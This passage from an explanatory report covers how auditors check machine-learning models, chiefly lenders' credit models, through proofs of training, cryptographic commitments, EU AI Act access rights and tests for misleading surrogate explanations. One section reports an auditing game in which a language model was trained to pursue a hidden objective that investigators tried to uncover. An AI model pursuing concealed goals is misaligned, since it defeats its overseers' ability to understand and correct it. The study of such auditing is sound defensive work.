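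- **The random seed.** The company must calculate the seed from the dataset itself, using a function whose result changes unpredictably if even one record changes. The seed determines the model's starting point and the order of the records, so the company can't easily invent a second dataset that leads to the same model.
- **Memorization.** A model usually fits records best just after training on them. The auditor checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the records that the company says it had just used.
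- **Jumps.** An unusually large change between two checkpoints suggests that the company left something out.
- **Partial retraining.** The auditor repeats the training between a few suspicious checkpoints and compares the results.

For the memorization check, the auditor calculates

memorization = average loss on unseen records − loss on this record

where loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is. If the average loss on unseen records is 3.0 and the loss on one training record is 2.8, its memorization is 0.2. A single record may score high by chance, so the auditor averages over many.

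Choi and colleagues tested the checks mainly on GPT-2, a small language model by current standards. They detected invented checkpoints, a history spliced together from two training runs, and cases where the company had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. Testing 1% of the records took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

Extra data are harder to detect because the auditor can't test for memorization of records it doesn't know about. It has to notice a jump or happen to retrain the right part. The researchers acknowledge that a company could add a modest amount of data in a few places without detection. Adding or removing a few records would almost certainly go unnoticed. The researchers describe their checks as heuristics, not proofs.

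The method doesn't transfer directly to a lender's model. A random forest consists of separately trained trees, so it has no comparable series of checkpoints. Neural networks for tabular data often train on the same records many times, so the memorization check might need adjusting. However, a lender's model is usually small enough for the auditor to retrain completely. The difficulty is deciding how close the replica must be to the original, because hardware differences alone can prevent an exact match.

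### Proofs that keep the data secret

The checks above require the company to show the auditor its data and model. Cryptographic methods can avoid this. The company first publishes a commitment to its data and model, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the company from swapping them later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement about the data or model is true without revealing anything else.

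*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two of several systems that use these methods to prove different things. With Confidential-PROFITT, a company proves that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. With ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the company first proves that its committed model resulted from training on its committed data. An auditor can later request other calculations on the model and data, such as the share of positive labels in each group, and get a proof that the answers are correct.

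ZKBoost does something similar for XGBoost, which many financial companies use. To avoid differences in rounding, Melissaris and colleagues wrote a version of XGBoost that uses a fixed number of decimal places, with accuracy within 1% of the standard version's. The proof checks that each decision tree is the one the training program would have built from the committed data, without repeating the training. The researchers tested ZKBoost on three public datasets, including one on credit defaults.

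Other systems prove properties of the model's behaviour. FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues, addresses individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. *FairZK*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), measures fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, without a particular dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

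| System | What the company proves | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | It trained a decision tree under fairness constraints | Whether the training data are genuine |
| ZkAudit | Its model came from the committed data, and its answers about both are correct | Whether the training data are genuine |
| ZKBoost | Its XGBoost model came from the committed data | Whether the training data are genuine, and whether the model is fair |
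| FairProof | Its model treats similar people similarly | Whether groups have different approval rates |
| FairZK | Its model is fair, given summary information about the inputs | Whether that information describes the real applicants |

A proof of training shows that the model was trained on the committed data, but it doesn't show that the data are accurate. If the lender changed labels in its records before committing to them and then trained on the changed version, its proof would still be valid. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes companies that choose or forge the committed data, and notes that this is consistent with existing work on proofs of training. Melissaris and colleagues suggest adding proofs about the data, for example that they came from an approved source such as a census. This would help only if someone trustworthy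 had vouched for the source.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reviewed nine certification schemes and found that in six of them, at least under some conditions, a company could obtain a valid certificate for a model that behaves quite differently on new people. The paper proposes that the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data.

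They also give a formula for how much fresh data the auditor needs to estimate accuracy. With n new cases, the probability that the measured error rate is off by δ (delta) or more is at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

With 1,000 cases, there is less than a 1.4% chance that the estimate is off by five percentage points or more. A parity gap needs more cases because the auditor has to estimate two approval rates, each from only part of the sample.

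Even a sound certificate covers only the committed model, and the company might use a different model for real decisions. To rule this out, the company would have to prove to each applicant that the committed model produced their decision.

### Inferring what an undisclosed training set contains

If the company won't reveal any of its training data, the auditor may still be able to infer something about it from the model. *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, Xu and Chen, 2023) adapts a technique called shadow training to help customers who buy a custom model but can't see whether the seller collected the data it promised.

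They look for the sources of the data instead of individual records. In their experiment, the model judged whether film reviews were positive, and each film was a source. The method has four steps:

1. The inspector collects its own reviews and trains shadow models on some of the films but not others.
2. It trains a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether the training data included a particular film.
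3. It applies this classifier to the seller's model to find out which films the seller probably used.
4. It uses its own reviews of those films to estimate how diverse and fair the hidden data are.

The method measures fairness as the difference between two groups' average labels, so it estimates bias in the training labels rather than in the model's decisions. The lender's example shows that the two can be very different.

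The inspector identified whether a film was in the training data with up to 87% accuracy. The researchers also report up to 99.3% confidence in their estimates of diversity and fairness. Both figures are the best results for one kind of language task. For a lender, the sources might be bank branches or colleges, but it may be harder to identify the source of a few columns of financial data than to tell which film a review is about.

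The method also requires considerable cooperation, even though the data stays secret. The inspector can see the outputs of all the model's layers, and the researchers assume that whoever trains the model is honest and only the data supplier might lie. The inspector must also be able to sample from the same population as the hidden data, which Xu (2023), summarizing the work, acknowledges may be difficult in practice. An auditor who can collect such a sample could use it to test the model's decisions directly, which would usually give better evidence of whether the model is fair.

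### A language model with a hidden objective

Training data may matter more when the auditor doesn't know what problem to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues published an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

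The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects, and one of them alone might have been enough. The task was also quite different from auditing a lender, where the auditor already knows to look for unequal treatment and can measure it from the lender's decisions.

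## Documentation and legal rights to see data

To compare the lender's surrogate with honestly built ones, an auditor needs to know which program and records the lender used to make it, and what the lender set the program to optimize. The training data don't contain this information. The lender's documentation might, but the lender wrote it, so the auditor has to decide how much of it to believe.

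### What documentation contains

Several kinds of document can help an auditor:

- A datasheet describes a dataset, including where the records came from, how the company selected them and who labelled them.
- A model card summarizes a model's intended use and its test results, ideally for each group separately.
- A data-processing record lists what the company did to the data before training, such as removing duplicates or filling in missing incomes.
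- An explanation record describes how the company produced an explanation. For a surrogate, it would give the formula that the program minimized and the cases it learned from.

Documentation varies a lot in detail. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a model card is less informative than full records of training and testing.

The table sorts some claims that the lender might make by how an auditor could check them.

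| Claim in the lender's documents | How the auditor could check it | What the auditor still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain 10,000 applications, half from each group | Count the records | That these records trained the model |
| The labels are loan officers' decisions | Compare some labels with the officers' original files | That the files are genuine |
| The company removed only duplicate applications | Compare the raw data with the cleaned data | That the raw data are complete |
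| The model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B | Recalculate the rates from the recorded decisions | That applicants received those decisions |
| The company fitted the surrogate only for fidelity and simplicity | Repeat the fit | That the recorded outputs are the model's real ones |
| The company kept college default rates because they predict repayment | Train models with and without them | That this was the real reason |

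Biswas and colleagues would set all such documents aside. That seems too strict for claims the auditor can test against decisions applicants actually received, but it is reasonable for claims about motives, or when the company also supplies all the data for the check.

An auditor can usually rely more on a record that harms the company than on one that helps it. A model card that reports equal treatment is weak evidence, but an internal instruction to find a rule list with a gap below 0.05 would be strong evidence of intent. Missing records can matter too. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects, and a company required to keep dated test reports would find it harder to claim that it had run tests if it had no reports to show.

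### A recorded method for the lender's surrogate

Suppose that in January, before anyone complains, the lender files an explanation record with its regulator. The record commits the lender to the following method:

1. Use the model's outputs for last year's 1,000 applicants, a copy of which is in the file.
2. Build rules only from a fixed list of conditions.
3. Search for the rule list that minimizes error + 0.005 × length, and continue until the program proves that no better list exists.
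4. Present that list as the explanation.

In June, some of these applicants complain, and the lender presents its three-rule surrogate with a fidelity of 0.88 and a gap of 0.04. The auditor repeats the recorded search and finds a different three-rule list, with a fidelity of 0.92 and a gap of 0.18. The recorded formula, which is LaundryML's without the fairness weight, gives the auditor's list a score of 0.095 and the lender's 0.135, and lower scores are better. The recorded search therefore couldn't have produced the lender's list, but a search with enough weight on fairness could have.

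Because of the record, the lender can no longer give one of the harmless reasons mentioned earlier, such as using older data, without admitting that it departed from its own method and explaining why. The mismatch doesn't prove that the lender used a fairness weight or show whether the model itself is unfair.

The record needs every part because the lender could exploit any omission. If it contained the formula but not the fourth step, the lender could collect 50 lists without any fairness weight and present the one with the smallest gap. If it didn't specify the applicants, the lender could fit the surrogate to people for whom a fair-looking list happened to score best. If it didn't specify the conditions, the lender could leave out those that would reveal the gap.

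The record's date matters because a lender that writes the record after the complaint can describe whatever method leads to the surrogate it has already chosen. To prove the date, someone else has to hold a dated copy, or the lender has to publish a cryptographic commitment to the record, as in the proofs of training described earlier.

This check is an inference from how the search works, and it suits programs that find a provably best list. If a program's results vary from run to run, the auditor would need to repeat the fit many times, as in the earlier comparison with honest surrogates.

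### How false records would defeat the check

The lender could defeat the check by filing false outputs. If in January it recorded the surrogate's decisions as the model's, the auditor would measure a gap of 0.04 and a fidelity of 1.00, as with false answers to queries. The documents would agree with one another because they would all come from the surrogate.

The applicants' own letters would expose this. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 applicants complained. The surrogate gives a different decision from the model for 12% of applicants, so about 36 complainants would have a letter that contradicts the file. The lender couldn't easily prevent these contradictions in January, because it wouldn't know who was going to complain.

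If the lender could rewrite the file in June, it could correct the entries for the 300 complainants and leave the rest false. The file would then show approval rates of about 52% and 43%, a gap of 0.09 instead of the real 0.20. The surrogate would have a fidelity of 0.96 on the file, and no complainant could contradict the file. An early, fixed record is useful even if the lender is dishonest, because the lender has to decide what to falsify before it knows which entries the auditor can check.

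### The case for more than queries

Casper and colleagues define outside-the-box access as access to information about how a company developed and uses a system, including documentation, code, training data, methods, settings and the results of the company's own tests. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect and modify the model's inner workings.

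"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a system queries and see its outputs. Auditors can't try every input, so their results depend on which ones they think to try. A company that knows the tests can change its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Queries also show only the combined effect of a system's parts. If a lender had a filter that overruled some of the model's decisions, an auditor who could only send queries couldn't study the filter and the model separately.

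Outside-the-box access gives auditors the company's code and settings, which saves them work because finding good settings can take weeks or months. Knowing the company's methods can help them decide where to look for problems, for example if the people who labelled the data weren't representative. The data can help them trace a problem to its source, and internal test reports show what the company knew and how it responded. Casper and colleagues also expect companies to take fewer risks if they have to document their choices for auditors.

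*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit requires at least the ability to query the specific system being audited, because queries give concrete evidence about it. A datasheet can't show how a lender's model treats a particular applicant. The paper also claims that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the company gives auditors the same answers as everyone else.

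Casper and colleagues support their case with a survey of earlier research, much of it about large image and language models, and don't compare audits with and without documents. Their argument for white-box access is weaker when auditors are estimating a lender's parity gap, because Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's inner layers improved those estimates only slightly. Auditors can't tell from a model's outputs how the surrogate was chosen, so Casper and colleagues' argument for documents is stronger for audits of whether the company misrepresented its model.

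### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies object that auditors might leak their trade secrets. For powerful models, a leak could also endanger the public by letting others misuse them. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with similar problems, and suggest three kinds of safeguard.

The first is technical and would let an auditor run analyses on a model through a remote interface while the model stays on the company's servers. The auditor could still reconstruct the model from some combinations of results, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for companies to challenge particular requests.

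Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. The legal safeguards would resemble those in financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules. The researchers argue that a company's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

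They conclude that these measures can make the risk of leaks comparable to that of common existing practices. This conclusion is based on judgement rather than measurement. They also acknowledge that there are no widespread norms for secure AI audits yet and that designing suitable interfaces is still an open research problem.

Even with these safeguards, companies have reason to refuse access because an audit could reveal poor performance or careless management, which could damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues expect companies to keep limiting access unless the law requires them to grant it.

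Privacy is a separate problem, because a lender's records describe applicants who never agreed to an audit. Casper and colleagues discuss a proposal to let auditors develop their analysis on mock data and then submit it to be run on the real data. This would avoid the bias that Zaccour and colleagues found when audits relied on artificial records, because the final results would come from real records. But if the company runs the analysis, the auditor has to trust the company to return the true results.

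### What regulators may see

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 11 of the Act requires the provider of such a system to draw up technical documentation before the system is put on the market or into service, and to keep that documentation up to date. A lender that built its own model would be the provider, while one that bought a model would depend on the seller's documents.

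The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include:

- what the system is designed to optimize, and the main design choices and the reasons for them
- datasheets on where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the measures used to test for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts
- test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible
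- relevant changes to the system over its lifetime.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form. These requirements would give an auditor of the lender's model a lot to check, but a signature from the lender's own staff identifies who is responsible for a report without proving that it is true. The list has no item for surrogates fitted later in response to a complaint. The closest item covers technical measures that help the system's user, here the lender, interpret its outputs. An explanation record like the one in the example would therefore probably be voluntary unless a regulator asked for it.

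National market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcement. For a lender under EU financial supervision, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, in the version of July 27, 2026, the provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that the authority needs for its tasks. Access can be remote, and the authority must keep what it learns confidential.

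The rules on source code are stricter. The authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and have exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. A written formula is therefore especially useful, because a regulator can use it to write its own search program without asking for the lender's code.

Article 74 doesn't specifically grant access to the decisions that applicants received after the model went into use. An authority would have to obtain those through its general powers over products on the market, which the article leaves in place.

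Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, have a less direct route. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that they should send requests for information under the AI Act to the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. These bodies keep any powers under other laws to ask companies directly. The original version of *Article 77, EU AI Act* also lets them ask the authority to organize tests of a high-risk system.

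Fairness checks need a record of each person's group, but European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The Digital Omnibus extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A lender, for example, is allowed to collect the data but isn't required to.

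### Why the access rules don't yet help with lenders

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

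The postponement covers both the classification of systems as high-risk and the documentation duty, so Article 74's right to see training data will probably be of little practical use against a lender before December 2027.

Even after the deadline, a system that was already in use before it doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus's explanation of this grace period doesn't address whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. If retraining doesn't count, a lender could keep using an undocumented model for years.

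### What outside auditors may see

Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organization a government has designated to assess products. The company chooses the notified body, but has to declare in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another one. This makes it harder for a company to apply to several bodies and keep the most favourable result.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant to its work. The body can demand more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the system before applying again.

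These powers don't extend to the lender, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. A consulting firm that audits the lender has no comparable right under these provisions, so it sees only what its contract allows unless a court or another law gives it more access.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have a recent bias audit by an independent auditor before they use software tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules in 2023 that normally require the audit to use historical data, meaning data from employers' actual use of the tool. Several employers can pool their data, but an employer that has already used the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data.

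If there aren't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use other test data. The published summary then has to explain why and describe how the auditor generated or obtained the test data. The auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, a calculation similar to the disparate impact ratio.

Historical data are better than training data for measuring how a tool treats people, because they come from its actual use. However, employers or the tool's seller normally supply them and could sample selectively, as described earlier. An audit that pools data from several employers can also miss a problem at one of them if the others' results offset it.

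### What researchers may see

Independent researchers have the weakest legal rights to see training data. The AI Act gives such rights to authorities and notified bodies. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but not from lenders. To study a lender's model, researchers would usually need the company's consent, public records or data that applicants chose to share.

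Limited access also affects the quality of official audits. Casper and colleagues warn that researchers outside the industry will struggle to improve audit methods without enough access. If little research shows what better access could achieve, companies can more easily argue that it would bring little benefit.

### What affected people may see

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives rights to people in the EU who receive automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on these rights in a 2025 case about a customer in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given her meaningful information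 about the logic of the decision, and another court asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sets out the ruling's main requirements. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An algorithm alone isn't enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

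The words "actually applied" seem to count against a misleading surrogate, although the case wasn't about one. If the lender rejected someone because of her neighbourhood and its rule list gives her job tenure as the reason, the list doesn't describe what the lender did. A court might still accept an honest approximation, because the explanation also has to be short and clear. The ruling doesn't set a minimum fidelity, so courts would have to decide how much accuracy a company may give up for simplicity.

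Information about how different data would have changed the result is easier to check. If the lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her with one more year in the same job, a regulator could change that entry and run the real model again. This tests the explanation for one person without a surrogate model.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. A company that believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The judgment's headnote also lists checking the accuracy of the information among its subjects.

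Chapter IX of the AI Act adds a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of individual decisions. But an explanation of one applicant's decision doesn't include other people's records. To measure a parity gap, the applicant would still have to join a group lawsuit or persuade a regulator to investigate.

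## The auditor's own sample, when the model answers honestly

A regulator investigating an applicant's complaint can collect a reference sample without the lender's help, for example a thousand people looking for similar loans. The regulator sends their records to the lender and gets back the model's decisions. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call access to a company's unmanipulated answers ideal but unrealistic. If the lender answers honestly, the auditor can measure the model's gap directly, without the surrogate.

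### Measuring both gaps on the same people

The auditor takes four steps:

1. Collect people from both groups, with each person's group and every input the model needs.
2. Get the model's decision on each person.
3. Run the lender's surrogate on the same people.
4. Calculate the approval rates of both, and the share of people on whom they agree.

Suppose the auditor finds 500 people from each group, and the results happen to match those for the lender's own 1,000 applicants, including the 120 disagreements between the model and the surrogate. Another sample would give slightly different figures. For a gap between two approval rates p, measured on n people in each group, the 95% margin of error is

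1.96 × √(p_A × (1 − p_A) ÷ n_A + p_B × (1 − p_B) ÷ n_B)

With the model's approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 500 people per group, this comes to about 0.06.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's parity gap | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Surrogate's parity gap | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Fidelity | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Amount by which the surrogate understates the gap | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The model's gap among people like these is therefore probably between 0.14 and 0.26. Its estimated disparate impact ratio is 0.67, with a margin of about 0.09, so the true ratio is very likely below the usual threshold of 0.8. To halve the margins, the auditor would need four times as many people. Sampling the groups equally also helps, since 800 people from A and 200 from B would widen the margin for the model's gap from 0.06 to 0.08.

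The last row has the smallest margin of the three rows about gaps, because the auditor ran both models on the same people. If the sample happens to include unusually many well-off members of A, the model and the surrogate will both approve more of them, and both gaps will grow. Most of this sampling error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one gap from the other, because only the 120 people on whom the two disagree affect the difference.

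The auditor can calculate the margin from Balagopalan and colleagues' error scores of +1, −1 and 0, which average −0.08 in group A and +0.08 in group B. The variance in each group is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, so the margin is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.1136 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.04. If the auditor had tested the model on one sample of 1,000 and the surrogate on another, the margin would have been 0.09, and reducing it to the paired test's 0.04 would have taken more than four times as many people.

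So the lender's surrogate hides between 0.12 and 0.20 of the gap. The honest surrogate in the earlier example, whose errors were evenly spread, would hide only about 0.05. The auditor has shown that the explanation is misleading, but not that the lender intended it to be.

### Does a misleading surrogate fail on new people?

A company that fits its surrogate to the suing set doesn't know who will be in the auditor's sample, so an auditor might hope that the surrogate imitates the model well for the people who complained and badly for everyone else. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this in 2021.

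They trained four kinds of black-box model on 67% of each of the four datasets described earlier, used 16.5% as the suing set, and withheld the other 16.5% from the simulated company as a test set. They repeated this for ten random splits. The surrogates were logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees.

For each combination, the researchers fitted surrogates under 300 different limits on unfairness. They kept only those that no other surrogate beat on both fidelity and fairness. Plotting these gives a curve showing how much fidelity a company must give up for each reduction in apparent unfairness. They drew separate curves for the parity gap and for three measures that compare people with the same true outcome, such as defendants who didn't reoffend. Running one attack at one limit took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

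The curves for the test set were similar to those for the suing set, so surrogates that hid much of a model's unfairness from the complainants also hid it from people the company had never considered, at about the same fidelity. A few surrogates lost considerable fidelity on new people, but an auditor who relied on such drops to detect misleading surrogates would miss most of them. The researchers add that a company could make the drops smaller with training methods designed to keep a model fair on new data.

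This result isn't very surprising, because a logistic regression or a short rule list is too simple to memorize a thousand people and has to hide the gap through broad patterns that also hold for others. The suing and test sets were also random parts of the same data. Real complainants differ from other applicants, so real surrogates might lose more fidelity than these did.

Chance also makes small drops in fidelity hard to interpret. The suing set and the test set for the Florida data each contained about 1,000 people. When fidelity is about 0.88, it can easily differ by up to three percentage points between two samples of that size, even when nothing is wrong.

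Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that auditors can't rely on fidelity or changes in it. But their result helps an auditor who has the model's outputs on the new people, because the mismatch between the model's parity gap and the surrogate's also persists. The neural network trained on the Florida data had a parity gap of 0.28 on both the suing set and the test set. If a surrogate shows half of that gap on both sets, the auditor will find the same discrepancy on either one.

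A steady fidelity score shows that the surrogate imitates the model about as well for other people as for the complainants. It doesn't show that the surrogate reproduces the gap accurately, or that the company chose the surrogate honestly.

### Using an old surrogate for a new model

Companies often update their models, so an auditor might also expect a misleading surrogate to stop matching the model after an update. To test this, Aïvodji and colleagues fitted a surrogate to one kind of model and measured its fidelity to the other three.

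In many cases the fidelity stayed high. On Adult Income, for example, a logistic regression fitted to a neural network agreed with it on 95% of cases, and with an AdaBoost model on 94%, a random forest on 95% and an XGBoost model on 93%. The researchers had limited the surrogate's unfairness to 0.05 on a measure that compares men and women who actually earned less than $50,000. However, the neural network's own unfairness was only 0.06, so the surrogate had to be only slightly fairer than the network. Some other surrogates didn't transfer within the researchers' limit.

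Models trained on the same data tend to agree on most cases, which limits how much fidelity a surrogate can lose when one model replaces another. If an update changes 5% of the decisions, a surrogate that matched the old model 95% of the time will still match the new one at least 90% of the time. High fidelity therefore doesn't prove that the lender built its surrogate for its current model.

### How many different gaps fit the same fidelity

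Since fidelity alone reveals so little, Aïvodji and colleagues looked for another way to measure the risk of fairwashing. They considered all surrogates whose loss, a measure of how badly they imitate the model, is at most

(1 + τ) × the loss of a reference surrogate

where τ (tau) sets how much worse than the reference a surrogate may be. Using a method by Coston and colleagues, they searched this set for the smallest and largest parity gaps. If even the smallest gap is close to the model's, the company has no faithful surrogate with which to mislead anyone.

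The experiments used surrogates fitted with unfairness limits from 0.01 to 0.10 and found the range of gaps among all surrogates with the same loss. On Adult Income, the range was wider and misleading surrogates reached higher fidelity than on the Florida data.

An auditor with honest outputs could run the same search on the reference sample. Suppose that rule lists with a fidelity of at least 0.88 to the lender's model could have any gap from 0.03 to 0.30. A fidelity of 0.88 would then be almost no evidence that the surrogate's gap was right. If the range were only 0.15 to 0.23, the same fidelity would be much more reassuring. The counting bound from earlier allows any gap from −0.04 to 0.44 at this fidelity, but it doesn't account for simple rules being unable to single out individuals.

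The researchers also suggest training a classifier to tell misleading surrogates from honest ones, perhaps by looking for subgroups where fidelity is low. They didn't test this. An auditor who has the model's honest outputs could create the training examples by fitting some surrogates with a fairness constraint and others without.

### When the sample doesn't resemble the applicants

A reference sample measures how the model treats the people in it, who may not be much like the lender's applicants. The model in the training data example approves everyone with strong finances and nobody else. Among applicants, 60% of group A and 40% of group B had strong finances, so the gap was 0.20. If the auditor samples local residents, of whom 50% of A and 45% of B have strong finances, the gap will be only 0.05. A larger sample of residents would make this estimate more precise, but it would not correct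 for the difference between residents and applicants.

The auditor can correct for this if someone supplies the share of applicants with strong finances in each group. Applying the model's approval rates to those shares gives 0.60 and 0.40 again. But this works only if the auditor knows which characteristics both differ between residents and applicants and affect the model's decisions.

The auditor may also not know everyone's group. Suppose the auditor guesses it from names and is right for 90% of people in each group. Then 90% of the people labelled A would belong to A and 10% to B, so the model would approve 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of them. By the same calculation, it would approve 42% of those labelled B. The measured gap would be 0.16 instead of 0.20, or 0.12 if the guesses were right 80% of the time.

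These figures apply only if wrong guesses are unrelated to the decisions. If the auditor guessed people's groups from their neighbourhoods and the model also used neighbourhoods, the measured gap could be too large. Asking people for their group when collecting the sample would avoid both problems, though some will refuse to answer.

### Does the auditor still need the explanation?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, see little reason to check the surrogate if an auditor can measure the gap without it. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a rejection to a customer who may sue. The bank has no incentive to reveal anything that would help the customer.

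They argue that the bank also has plenty of harmless-looking explanations to choose from. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if..." for each person. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one kind of model also worked for another kind that had made the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give each model a different explanation for a prediction they shared.

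An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. But Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with this access can test the model for discrimination on her own reference dataset. They conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". Even if she had the source code and training data, they would advise her to ignore the company's explanations, because nobody can say which of several plausible ones is correct.

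This is right as far as the model's fairness goes. In the lender's case, the auditor found the 0.20 gap without the surrogate, and checking the surrogate added nothing to that finding.

This argument is less convincing when the question is whether the lender misrepresented its model, because the surrogate is the evidence. An auditor who ignored the surrogate would never learn that it understated the gap by 0.16. Applicants also receive explanations but cannot query the model. If a regulator tests a surrogate once, everyone who receives it can find out whether to believe it.

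Bordt and colleagues' argument is also about explanations of single decisions. It may be impossible to say whether income or job tenure was the true reason for one rejection, but a surrogate for the whole model implies an approval rate for each group, which an auditor can check. The company can still choose among many surrogates, so the ambiguity Bordt and colleagues describe remains.

They acknowledge that more research is needed on what queries can establish about a model's legality. They don't object to an examiner using methods similar to explanation algorithms, provided she designs and runs them herself. Such methods can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Measuring how differently a model treats men and women won't reveal that it treats people over 70 strangely, but a readable imitation of the model might.

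### Comparing the model with real outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed an audit of this kind. Their auditor can't query the model but has a set of records with the risk scores that the model gave and the true outcomes, such as whether each borrower defaulted. The auditor trains two readable models on the same records:

- The mimic model predicts the black-box model's scores. It is an honest surrogate that the auditor builds.
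- The outcome model predicts what really happened.

Both have the same additive form, in which a person's predicted risk is a sum of separate contributions:

risk = constant + contribution of each input + contributions of pairs of inputs

(For yes-or-no outcomes, the model converts this sum into a probability.) The auditor can therefore compare the two models one input at a time by subtracting one model's contribution from the other's. If being 19 adds less risk in the mimic model than in the outcome model, the black-box model may be underestimating the risk of 19-year-olds. The auditor gets a margin of error for each difference by repeating the training on different parts of the data.

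Tan and colleagues first tried the method on models they already knew something about. One was a simple formula for the risk that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula adds three points for one circumstance and one point for each of two others. From 126,457 records, the mimic model recovered these weights exactly and gave the other inputs no weight. For a Chicago police risk score, the researchers included eight inputs that the police said they used and eight that they said they didn't, including race and sex. The mimic model gave importance only to the eight that the police said they used.

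They also audited the lender Lending Club, using loans from 2007 to 2011. According to the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more during the housing crisis of 2007 and 2008 than afterwards. The company's scores reflected this change much less, perhaps because it updated its model slowly. An auditor who looked only at gaps between protected groups would have missed this difference.

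The researchers include race and sex in the mimic model even if the company doesn't use them. If the auditor left race out, the mimic model would spread its effect across the inputs correlated with it, where it is harder to see. Including race helps reveal bias, but an effect of race in the mimic model doesn't prove that the company's model uses race, because the effect might come from something else the auditor hasn't measured.

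### A test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues test whether this is likely by checking whether the mimic and outcome models make errors on the same people. Suppose the lender's model uses credit card debt, which the auditor's data lack. For applicants with unusually high debts, the mimic model will mispredict the lender's score and the outcome model will mispredict the chance of default, so the sizes of the two models' errors will be positively correlated.

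The correlations were zero or very close to it for the New York, Chicago and Lending Club data. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, the commercial risk score that courts in Broward County used for the defendants in the Florida data. The Florida data, which ProPublica had obtained through a public records request, therefore probably lacked something important.

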